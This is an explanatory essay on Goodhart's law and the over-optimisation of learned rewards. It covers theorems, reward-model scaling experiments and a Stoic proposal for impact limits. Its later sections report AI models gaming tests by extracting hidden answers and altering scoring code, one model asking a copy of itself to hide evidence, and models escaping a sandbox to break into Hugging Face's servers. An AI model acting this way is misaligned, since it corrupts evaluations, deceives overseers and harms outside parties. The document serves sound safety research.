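The post's general result has the same pattern. If the errors have a heavy enough tail compared with the true values, the average true value of the top scorers eventually returns to the average of all options. If the errors have thinner tails than an exponential distribution and true value has no ceiling, the top scorers' average true value keeps growing. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply the same contrast to reward models and point out that a reward learned from data always has some error.

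A commenter on the original post objects to calling this result "catastrophic", because an agent that does no better than chance has only returned to where it started, and a company could read the theorem as proof that optimisation does no harm. The reply is that with independent errors the average can't fall below chance, and that how harmful chance performance is depends on the agent. A random plan from a weak agent does little, but a superintelligent system might be able to bring about almost any state of the world, and a state picked at random could be a global catastrophe.

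Heavy-tailed errors can also do damage when selection is still mild. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective a decision-maker can safely be when errors follow a power law. Their rough rule is that the selected fraction should be no smaller than the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, the decision-maker should take at least the top 14%. Taking only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.99, their corresponding rule allows a selection as narrow as one in 50 billion.

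El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system that asks a user after each item whether to adjust its recommendations up or down. The measure used to choose the system's settings correctly represents the user's underlying taste but underestimates how much past recommendations change what the user asks for. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scores 56,539 on the true goal, while the setting that scores highest on the measure scores only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard so simple a model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a fairly high correlation is compatible with losing almost all of the achievable score on the true goal.

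All the general results so far assume that the errors are independent of true value. Another commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* finds this implausible, because proxies typically fail when the situation changes rather than at random. The delivery agent's score, for example, fails when the situation changes.

If the errors in the scores are not independent of true value, selecting for high scores can do far worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but selecting for ever higher scores makes the average true value fall without limit. Worse options have heavier-tailed errors in this case, so the very highest scores come mostly from terrible options.

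Reducing the errors on only some options can make the outcome worse. In a counterexample from the comments on the post, true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options are scored exactly. To score 10, an option needs either a true value 10 standard deviations above the mean or an ordinary value and an error of about 4.5 standard deviations. Ordinary options with large errors are far more common, so the top scorers are worth at most about 1 however hard the agent searches. If every option had errors of that size, the top scorers would be worth about a fifth of their scores, and their value would keep rising as the agent searched harder.

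In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) sort the possible results into four cases by what happens as selection on the proxy becomes extreme.

| Case | What happens to true value | What happens to the correlation among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
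| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" for a negative correlation among the top scorers, so the two papers can describe the same example differently.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that if true values and errors are jointly normal, the effect is benign even when they are correlated, as long as the true values vary more than the errors. In their example with heavy-tailed errors, large errors go with low true values and the effect is strong. Thinner tails make this example worse. Once the threshold is very high, each further tenfold increase divides the average true value of the options above it by about 100 with one tail setting, and by about 10,000 with a thinner tail. Thin tails are therefore safe as a rule when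 errors are independent, but not in general.

### Low error in testing, high loss in use

Designers usually judge a reward model by its average error on test data. Users care more about regret, the gap between the best true value the agent could have achieved and the true value it did achieve. Suppose a learned function scores every delivery plan exactly, except those that close the roads, which it scores at 10 instead of −60. If one test plan in 100,000 closes the roads, the average error is 70 / 100,000, or 0.0007 points. If the best plan is worth 5, a maximiser still closes the roads, and its regret is 5 − (−60) = 65.

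Enough accuracy would prevent this. The agent prefers night shifts if the score for closing the roads drops below 5, which brings the average error below 0.00065. But the accuracy needed depends on how rare road closures are in the test data. If only one plan in 10 million closes the roads, an average error of 0.000007 still allows the same disaster.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. They also prove that, for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. They attribute this mismatch between error and regret mainly to the agent reaching different situations from those in the data once it optimises the learned reward.

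These worst-case results show that a reward model can pass its tests and still lead to disaster, but not how often training produces such a model. In practice, developers can keep collecting labels while the agent trains, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips of new behaviour. Once the agent has tried closing the roads in a simulation, raters can give the plan a low rating, but this doesn't help with a plan that the agent first tries in the real world.

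### How much a capable agent has to be told

An agent has to find a bad option before it can do harm with it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent will end in catastrophe unless its designers give it a prohibitive amount of information about what they want. The argument covers "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. In the paper's setting, the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment.

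True reward in their model lies between −1 and 1, and the result uses four further terms:

- **Contemporary value** is the best average reward from acting with no information about the environment or about what people want. A humanoid robot with a random control network falls over, which is useless but harmless.
- **Primordial value** is the best average true reward from fully optimising a function that contains no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value.
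- The **safety threshold** lies between these two levels, and an average reward below it counts as catastrophic.
- **Attainability** is the chance that an agent with full knowledge of its environment can bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in.

Their Theorem 1 says that if a fully capable agent reaches the safety threshold *s*, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

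(1 / *p*) × [*s* log₂(*s* / *q*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*) / (1 − *q*))]

Here *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and *q* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. With *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the designers need at least 2.33 million bits.

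A simplified case from the paper explains the multiplication. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe and that the outcomes fall at random into a million groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designers don't know which. The proxy therefore has to point to a safe outcome in each group about half the time. That takes at least 2.33 bits per group, or 2.33 million bits in total.

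But 2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.33 million comparisons to supply that much information. At four seconds each, that would take about 2,600 hours. Real comparisons carry less than a full bit, so the work would take longer, but a large company could still afford it.

Marklund and colleagues use a different estimate and also reach a prohibitive figure. Their example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. It might loosen the safety settings that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An outcome here is a complete record of the agent's future observations. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need a contingency plan covering millions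 or billions of outcomes.

This estimate treats picking out a safe outcome as if it required describing that outcome in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes fewer than 7 bits, however long its full description is. The two tasks take the same number of bits only if safe outcomes are extremely rare, about one in 2^(8 trillion) for a one-terabyte description. Making uninformed optimisation worse raises the theorem's bound only modestly, from 2.3 million to 9 million bits if *q* falls from 0.01 to one in a million.

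Lower attainability raises the bound much faster. At an attainability of one in a billion, people would need to make at least 2.3 billion comparisons, which would take about 2.6 million hours. The information would still fit into 290 megabytes, far less than the text of the English Wikipedia. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on whether designers can extract information about values from sources other than ratings.

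Theorem 1 also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, a designer who learned that closing the roads at five o'clock is terrible would learn nothing about closing them at one minute past five. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They group outcomes into clusters, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward and the rewards of different clusters are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* becomes the attainability of the most attainable cluster.

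They argue that clustering is unlikely to help much in the coding example. They assume that an agent can attain either all the outcomes in a cluster or none, which makes a cluster no easier to reach than a single outcome. But suppose each outcome in a cluster has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. With 1,000 outcomes in each cluster, the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to about 2,330. With a million in each, it falls to about 4. The theorem then no longer shows that the task is hard, although 4 bits may not be enough.

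The truth probably lies between these extremes. "The city carries on much as before" describes a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. But such a broad cluster would also contain some bad outcomes, including ones where the harm is hard to notice. Assuming that clusters are independent is too pessimistic in one respect, because someone who objects to closing the roads would probably object to closing the railway. An agent can also generalise in the wrong way, as in Soares's example of the dolls that proclaim happiness.

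The theorems give good reason to think that outcome-based objectives become harder to specify as agents can reach more of the possible outcomes, but they do not prove that the information needed to specify them cannot be obtained. Marklund and colleagues also prove that restraining the agent can make even a poor proxy useful.

### Whether capable agents maximise

All of this concerns an agent that maximises a fixed score, and capable agents may not work like that. The usual argument that they must is that others could otherwise exploit them. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Somebody could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until it ran out of money. Agents that maximise expected utility avoid such traps, and capable agents presumably do too, so they presumably behave like maximisers.

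The philosopher Adam Bales concludes in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) that this argument fails. One reason is that an agent can avoid the traps in other ways, for instance by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Even if it succeeded, the argument would show very little about what the agent pursues, because an agent that never leaves the depot also maximises some utility function.

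Developers today often stop training early and deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a model does not explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective once deployed. Some researchers worry that it may behave as though it did, and the paper leaves open when such models are safe.

A utility function can also level off beyond some point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes a proxy that always rises with the features it covers, so it doesn't apply to such a function. If the delivery score stopped rising once every parcel was on time, the agent would have no reason to keep improving punctuality. This helps less when outcomes are uncertain, because the agent can still raise its expected score by making success more likely. Suppose a day with no late parcels scores 10 and any other day scores 0. If night shifts achieve such a day 95% of the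 time and closing the roads achieves it 99.9% of the time, the expected scores are 9.5 and 9.99, so a maximiser still closes the roads. If both plans were certain to work, the score would give the agent no reason to prefer either.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the maximiser model on different grounds. He argues that a realistic utility function would have to cover too many interacting variables for any physical computer to evaluate. Drawing on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he describes goal-seeking as keeping many variables within acceptable limits rather than maximising one number.

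Heylighen's argument is a good reason to doubt that any agent could maximise a complete account of human values. But the delivery agent only has to maximise its crude learned score, which is easy to compute. Heylighen himself warns that reducing complex requirements to a simple measure leaves out countless unstated constraints and can cause severe side effects. His argument works better against the idea of an agent that searches every possible plan, although an agent could find the plan of closing the roads without an exhaustive search.

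### How fragile human values are

A proxy can be "slightly wrong" in two quite different ways: it can give a feature the wrong weight or no weight at all. In Neth's example, suppose the proxy counts happiness twice as heavily as beauty when they really matter equally. The agent chooses about 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, a total of 6.47 compared with the best possible 6.64. Even if the proxy weights happiness 100 times as heavily, the total is still about 1.97. The loss can grow without limit only when the proxy gives beauty no weight.

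In this model, human values are fragile if a proxy omits something but fairly robust if it gets the proportions wrong. The practical danger depends on whether learned functions tend to omit features. The delivery score omits traffic because traffic varied little across the plans the raters saw.

Systems that learn from a much wider range of material may leave out less of what people value. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values along with knowledge from the text people write, which allows them to focus on what is relevant. Ordinary writing includes a great deal about how much people dislike traffic jams, for example, whereas the reward function of Marklund and colleagues' robot contains no information about people. If Heylighen is right, comparing language models with that robot would be misleading.

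But, as in the earlier comparison with contraception, this knowledge protects the city only if it lowers the reward that developers train the model to maximise. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model too, so some of that knowledge probably carries over to it.

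## Over-optimisation observed in trained AI systems

A trained system can behave badly for three reasons. Its learned utility function may overrate the bad behaviour, its designers may have written a faulty score by hand, or the score may be fine but the system ignores it or disobeys its instructions. For example, the delivery agent might close the roads because a reward model overrated that plan, because a programmer told it only to minimise late parcels, or despite an order to leave the roads alone.

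*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that no trained model fully satisfies its objective. A model has limited capacity and learns from a finite sample, and training usually stops before the model reaches the best parameters available to it. Some bad behaviour would therefore remain even if the objective were perfect.

Testing whether harm grows with optimisation pressure requires keeping the scoring function fixed, varying the pressure and measuring the intended objective separately. Researchers have done this with reward models since 2022, but the evidence about current agents comes mostly from test results and incidents, in which nobody varied the pressure.

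### A gold model in place of human judges

Measuring the intended objective for a language model means paying people to rate many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its output, the gold score, as the true value of an answer. This gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

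For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the answers of a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

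The experiments used two methods to optimise against the proxy. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step to raise its proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

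### The fitted curves

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. It is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. If nothing has changed, it is zero. For best-of-*n* sampling it has a simple formula, where ln is the natural logarithm:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

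Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, *d* = √KL, and found that these two curves fit the gold score well:

- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

*R* is the gain in average gold score over the original model, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. This *R* is different from the impact *R* in the delivery table. The coefficient α sets how much the gold score rises as the answers move away from the original model's, and β sets how quickly those gains turn into losses. Both coefficients differ between methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data.

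The next table uses invented values for best-of-*n* sampling, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers per prompt | KL | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these values, sampling ten answers is enough to get most of the gain, but the losses take far more searching because KL grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Going from 147 answers to 60,000 loses a third of the gain, though the result is still better than the original model's. Whatever the coefficients, the best-of-*n* curve returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times.

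Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. They are less confident in the reinforcement learning formula near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they were more robust to optimisation. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable model automatically exploits a proxy more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

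No single measure of optimisation pressure works for both methods. Reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-*n* sampling to produce the same rise or fall in the gold score. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of a normally distributed true value, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, as it did in the earlier table of options searched, instead of falling. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. Some non-normal error distributions could also cause a fall.

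These experiments are the clearest evidence that harm grows with optimisation pressure on a learned utility function. The score was learned from comparisons, so the fall cannot be blamed on a badly hand-written score, and it can happen without the model disobeying anyone. But the gold model is only a substitute for people, and the experiments cannot detect errors in the human judgements themselves. For example, in OpenAI's work on learning from human feedback, people wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera. The raters thought it was grasping the object, so their labels rewarded this behaviour.

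Retraining the proxy on fresh labels should delay the fall in true reward. If developers retrain it *k* times at equal intervals, the reinforcement learning formula implies an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*, or about 1.4β*d* for four rounds. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round sum to *d*. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over repeated rounds.

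### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise. The experiments had no gold model, so the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the trained model's answers beat human-written ones, and used the win rate as the gold score. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

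Response length accounted for part of the over-optimisation, and models with less capacity relied on it more. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Removing one known flaw from a score evidently leaves others that the optimiser can exploit.

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how much a larger set of comparisons helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one. It treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and proves that no method can gain more than

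σ × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, *K* is the KL the optimiser may use, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. More optimisation can raise the limit on the gain only while *K* is the smaller of the two terms. After that, the amount of data sets the limit. With σ = 1, *p* = 1/1,000 and 300,000 comparisons, this limit is 3.6. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7.

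The paper tests the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The evaluation used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in *M* accounted for 57.1%. Plain ln *M* accounted for 99.0%, so this result hardly distinguishes the two logarithmic rules. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. All the experiments used best-of-*n* sampling or reweighted existing responses, and none used reinforcement learning or human labels.

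The theory also suggests why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Its ideal proxy gives each response its average gold score given the comparisons, so the scores are right on average even for the responses that the optimiser selects. Once such a proxy ran out of useful information, the gold score would stop rising but would not fall. A falling gold score therefore suggests that the proxy extrapolates badly, not just that it had too little data.

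Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot tell in advance where the peak is, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The successful prediction for 60,000 answers is only an apparent counterexample, because Gao and colleagues needed the gold scores to fit their curve. A company with only the proxy score would see it keep rising after the gold score had peaked. It could find the peak by paying people to rate samples during training, provided that the raters notice what has gone wrong and that the damage is reversible.

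Maier and colleagues also claim that general-purpose systems will plausibly end up in the "strong" case, where further optimisation makes the true outcome steadily worse. They base this on the kind of theorem discussed in the previous section and report no experiments of their own. The fitted curves fall without limit if extended far enough, but nobody has measured them that far. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model.

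### Reward hacking and hand-written scores

Many well-known examples of reward hacking involve a hand-written reward rather than a learned utility function. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle through the same three targets instead of finishing the race, because the game's hand-written score gave more points for circling.

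There is some evidence that hand-written scores also fail more badly under stronger optimisation. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested agents of different capability on faulty rewards. In some environments they found thresholds at which a more capable agent's behaviour changed abruptly and the true reward dropped. If this is common, people who extrapolate a smooth curve from weaker agents could underestimate the risk from stronger ones.

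Current language models often work on programming tasks, where automated tests decide whether a solution passes. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates frontier AI models, had trouble using such tasks to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% chance of success.

METR counted a solution as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

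If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, but this removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, and the interval is 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It believes from other evidence that the model is not far ahead of its competitors, so the 270-hour figure probably reflects the scoring more than the model's ability.

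Two of the three explanations apply here. A test suite that passes a copied answer is a faulty hand-written score, and a model that uses a forbidden strategy is ignoring its instructions. METR's definition of cheating covers both, and its post does not give the number of attempts of each kind. Training may also have taught the model to value passing tests over solving problems, but the evaluation cannot confirm this.

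The case is fairly weak evidence about optimisation pressure. METR did not train the model against its tasks, so it observed behaviour the model already had. A record cheating rate would fit the idea that more capable models exploit more flaws, but models differ in many other ways, and METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect the rate.

Other models have shown the same behaviour. METR reported in 2025 that frontier models altered scoring code and copied reference answers left in the task files. In the same year, Palisade Research set reasoning models to play chess against a stronger program, and some of the models tried to delete or modify their opponent's software.

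METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. If developers penalised every suspicious thought, the absence of such thoughts would become a proxy for good behaviour, and training could improve the proxy without improving the behaviour.

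OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

### Language models that have to keep a balance

A system can go to extremes even when its score penalises them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested this in *BioBlue* (2025) with four simple tasks in which the best policy is to hold a steady level or balance two goals. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each for ten trials of 100 steps. At every step, the model received the full history and its latest rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

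**Keeping a level near a target.** Each unit the model consumed raised the level and earned 1 point. But at each step where the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points per unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded with a single level. With two independent levels, they often did well for a while and then pushed one far too high. In one trial, GPT-4o mini finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. Near the end it consumed 325 units in one step, which earned 325 points and brought a penalty of more than 100,000.

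**Balancing two totals.** The model had 10 units to divide between two totals at each step. The reward for adding to a total shrank as that total grew, and a penalty applied when the two became unequal. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the same total from step 11 onwards. By the task's formulas, it earned about 254 points for adding to the totals, when an even split would have earned about 337, and it lost about 21,000 points to the imbalance penalty. Results improved when the prompt hinted that balance was beneficial, but GPT-4o mini still put everything into one total in a trial with the hint.

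**Harvesting a renewable stock.** Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then took too little, repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 when, under the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 at every step without shrinking the stock.

A faulty hand-written score cannot explain these results. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that the action with the best rewards was always the intended one, so the models could gain nothing by gaming the task. They suggest that training may have taught the models to maximise by default, or to add rewards together in a way that makes it acceptable to neglect one goal. Either would be an error in what the models had learned to value. They also suggest that the models may simply have continued the pattern of their own recent answers.

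In the printed logs, at least the most dramatic cases look more like pattern-copying than maximisation. In the trial that ended 10,978 units too high, GPT-4o mini's doses went up in fives, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325. Consumption had no upper limit, so an agent trying to maximise it would have asked for an enormous amount straight away. Claude 3.5 Haiku's split between the two totals similarly shifted by one at a time, from 6 and 4 to 10 and 0. Copying is a less obvious explanation for trials in which the doses rose irregularly, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose claim to describe only the behaviour, not its mechanism.

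Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some trials succeeded throughout, but that models which had gone wrong usually did not recover. The failures appeared long before the history filled the models' context windows. Long tests are useful because a ten-step trial would have missed many of these failures. However, the results provide little evidence about optimisation pressure, because more steps gave the models more chances to drift without making them search harder for a high score. The trials also used only two small, older models, so they do not establish how current ones would behave.

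### The Hugging Face incident

The outcomes so far were confined to test environments, but in July 2026, two OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation did not call for the break-in, which makes it a large-scale side effect.

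The models were reportedly trying to obtain the solution to one test in a benchmark called ExploitGym. If so, the solution would have helped them score well, which fits the explanation that the score rewarded the wrong thing. They also crossed boundaries that OpenAI had set, so a failure to respect restrictions is part of the explanation too. The models were running without their usual safeguards for the evaluation, and a released version might have refused. A faulty learned utility function may have contributed, but the incident gives no direct evidence of one.

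A single incident is weak evidence about the effect of optimisation pressure, because it offers no comparison with the same models under less pressure, but it is better evidence of how far the consequences can spread. When Gao and colleagues over-optimised a reward model, the worst result was a poor answer to a prompt. The models in OpenAI's evaluation could act on computers outside it, and a company with no part in the test bore the consequences.

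## Murray's proposal to build temperance into artificial agents

A working limit on impact might have kept the models in OpenAI's evaluation out of another company's servers. Gabriel Murray, of the University of the Fraser Valley in Canada, proposed such limits nine years earlier and drew on ancient ethics to justify them. Murray's *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (2017) is a position paper about Stoic virtue in general, and only one paragraph covers the proposal about impact. It gives no formula for impact and reports no experiment.

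### Stoic virtues for machines

Stoicism was a prominent school of philosophy in the Hellenistic period and under the Roman Empire. Its ethics is a form of virtue ethics, which starts from good character, whereas utilitarianism starts from the consequences of actions and deontology starts from duties. The Stoics held that only virtue is good, that being virtuous is always within a person's control, and that anything outside a person's control is neither good nor bad. They recognised four cardinal virtues: wisdom, justice, courage and temperance.

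Murray complains that most work on ethical AI looks only at actions and their results. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, similarly criticises reinforcement learning, likening it to a crude utilitarianism that always seeks more reward, and suggests constraining an AI's actions. Murray wants designers to examine an agent's internal states as well, partly because a very capable system in a restricted environment might cooperate only until someone releases it. Its good behaviour before then would not show what it was disposed to do afterwards.

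The Stoics placed good discipline, seemliness, modesty and self-control under temperance. Murray suggests that modesty in a machine could mean corrigibility, or openness to correction by people. Seemliness is a sense of what is appropriate, and his example of a system without it is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages on Twitter. Self-control could come from feedback and learning. He gives no separate example for discipline.

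Murray also considers how much an agent changes the world, which none of these qualities covers. He takes this concern from AI safety research, citing Nick Bostrom's idea of domesticity, in which an agent has a limited scope of activities and ambitions, and Bostrom's suggestion of telling an agent to achieve its goals with as little impact as possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which Murray also cites, proposed an "impact regulariser", a penalty for large changes that would be either defined by designers or learned by the agent.

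The step from Stoic temperance to limits on impact is therefore Murray's own, and it isn't obvious. Temperance mainly restrains a person's appetites, and a temperate person can still have a large impact on the world, as when a general who lives plainly conquers a continent.

### Limits outside the reward and limits inside it

Murray mainly argues that AI agents should "rarely be engaged in pure maximization" of a reward. They should instead maximise it subject to constraints on their impact, or have those constraints included in the reward. He also mentions satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, as an alternative.

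Murray presents the two ways of using constraints as alternatives and does not compare them, but they can lead to different choices. A constraint outside the reward is an impact limit. A constraint inside the reward is usually an impact penalty, which needs careful tuning. The delivery agent, which maximises *u* − λ*R*, chooses night shifts only if λ is between 0.75 and 2. Below that range, it cancels the orders or closes the roads. Above it, the agent chooses better routes, and once λ passes 4 it does nothing. An impact limit needs tuning too, but any limit from 2 up to just under 6 leads the agent to choose night shifts.

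### The paramedic algorithm

Murray says that he will sketch an algorithm for maximising within limits, and he does so later in the paper. He adapts it from the "paramedic ethics" that Collins and Miller wrote in 1992 for computer professionals who have to act with little time, little information and no deep knowledge of ethical theory. Their procedure combined utilitarian, deontological and social-contract ideas. Murray's version adds virtue:

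1. Gather data and determine the available actions.
2. For each action, check whether it satisfies the agent's obligations, for example to its human principal, to other agents and to the law.
3. Check whether the action accords with the cardinal virtues, or whether the agent's overseer would approve of it.
4. Estimate the action's expected utility.
5. Choose the action with the highest expected utility among those that pass both checks.

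Suppose the delivery agent has a duty to customers to deliver the orders it has accepted, and a duty to obey the law. It estimates utility with the learned score *u*.

| Plan | Obligations | Virtues or approval | Learned score *u* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Do nothing | Pass | Pass | 0 | Allowed |
| B. Better routes | Pass | Pass | 4 | Allowed |
| C. Night shifts | Pass | Pass | 6 | Chosen |
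| D. Cancel every order likely to be late | Fail (customers) | Not needed | 9 | Excluded |
| E. Close the city's roads to other traffic | Fail (law) | Not needed | 10 | Excluded |

The agent makes the right choice only because its designers listed the right obligations. If they forget the duty to customers, cancelling orders passes the check on obligations. The virtue check might still reject it, since Murray counts honesty and fair dealing as part of justice. If it doesn't, the agent cancels the orders, because cancelling scores 9 and the alternative scores 6.

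In this example, all the safety comes from the filters. They raise the true value of the chosen plan from −60 to 5, while maximising among the remaining plans adds only one point, the gap between better routes and night shifts. Maximising also makes the filters' mistakes more dangerous, because it favours any harmful plan that passes with a high score. Suppose the checks wrongly pass one harmful plan in 100, and their mistakes are independent. If an agent thinks of 100 harmful plans that all outscore night shifts, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes and the agent carries out a harmful plan. With 1,000 such plans, the chance is over 99.99%.

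No step in Murray's algorithm measures impact, although he offers it as an example of limits on impact. Temperance can enter only through the check on virtues, as one of four considerations. The algorithm therefore omits the most useful feature of his proposal, which is that a limit on impact doesn't require a complete list of duties. A ceiling of 2 on *R* would exclude the cancellations even if nobody had thought about customers, but only with a measure of impact that gives cancelling orders a high value, which Murray leaves to others.

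### Vague virtues and an overseer to interpret them

A common objection to virtue ethics is that "do what a virtuous person would do" does not tell anyone what to do. Murray accepts that the principle is vague but argues that rival theories only look more precise. Two utilitarians with the same information about a situation can reach opposite conclusions. A simple rule can also lead to overconfidence or be applied perversely, for example by stimulating the pleasure centres of people's brains to raise their well-being.

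This is a fair reply to a rival philosopher, but it doesn't help a programmer who has to program the check on virtues. Murray's practical answer is an overseer, an idea he borrows from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano's "approval-directed" agent takes the actions it expects its overseer to rate highly, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. Its training can start from examples the overseer has labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and the agent can later help the overseer judge harder cases. Murray compares the overseer to the Stoics' Ideal Sage, an imagined person of perfect virtue whose conduct they used as a guide. Some Stoics had Socrates or Cato the Younger in mind.

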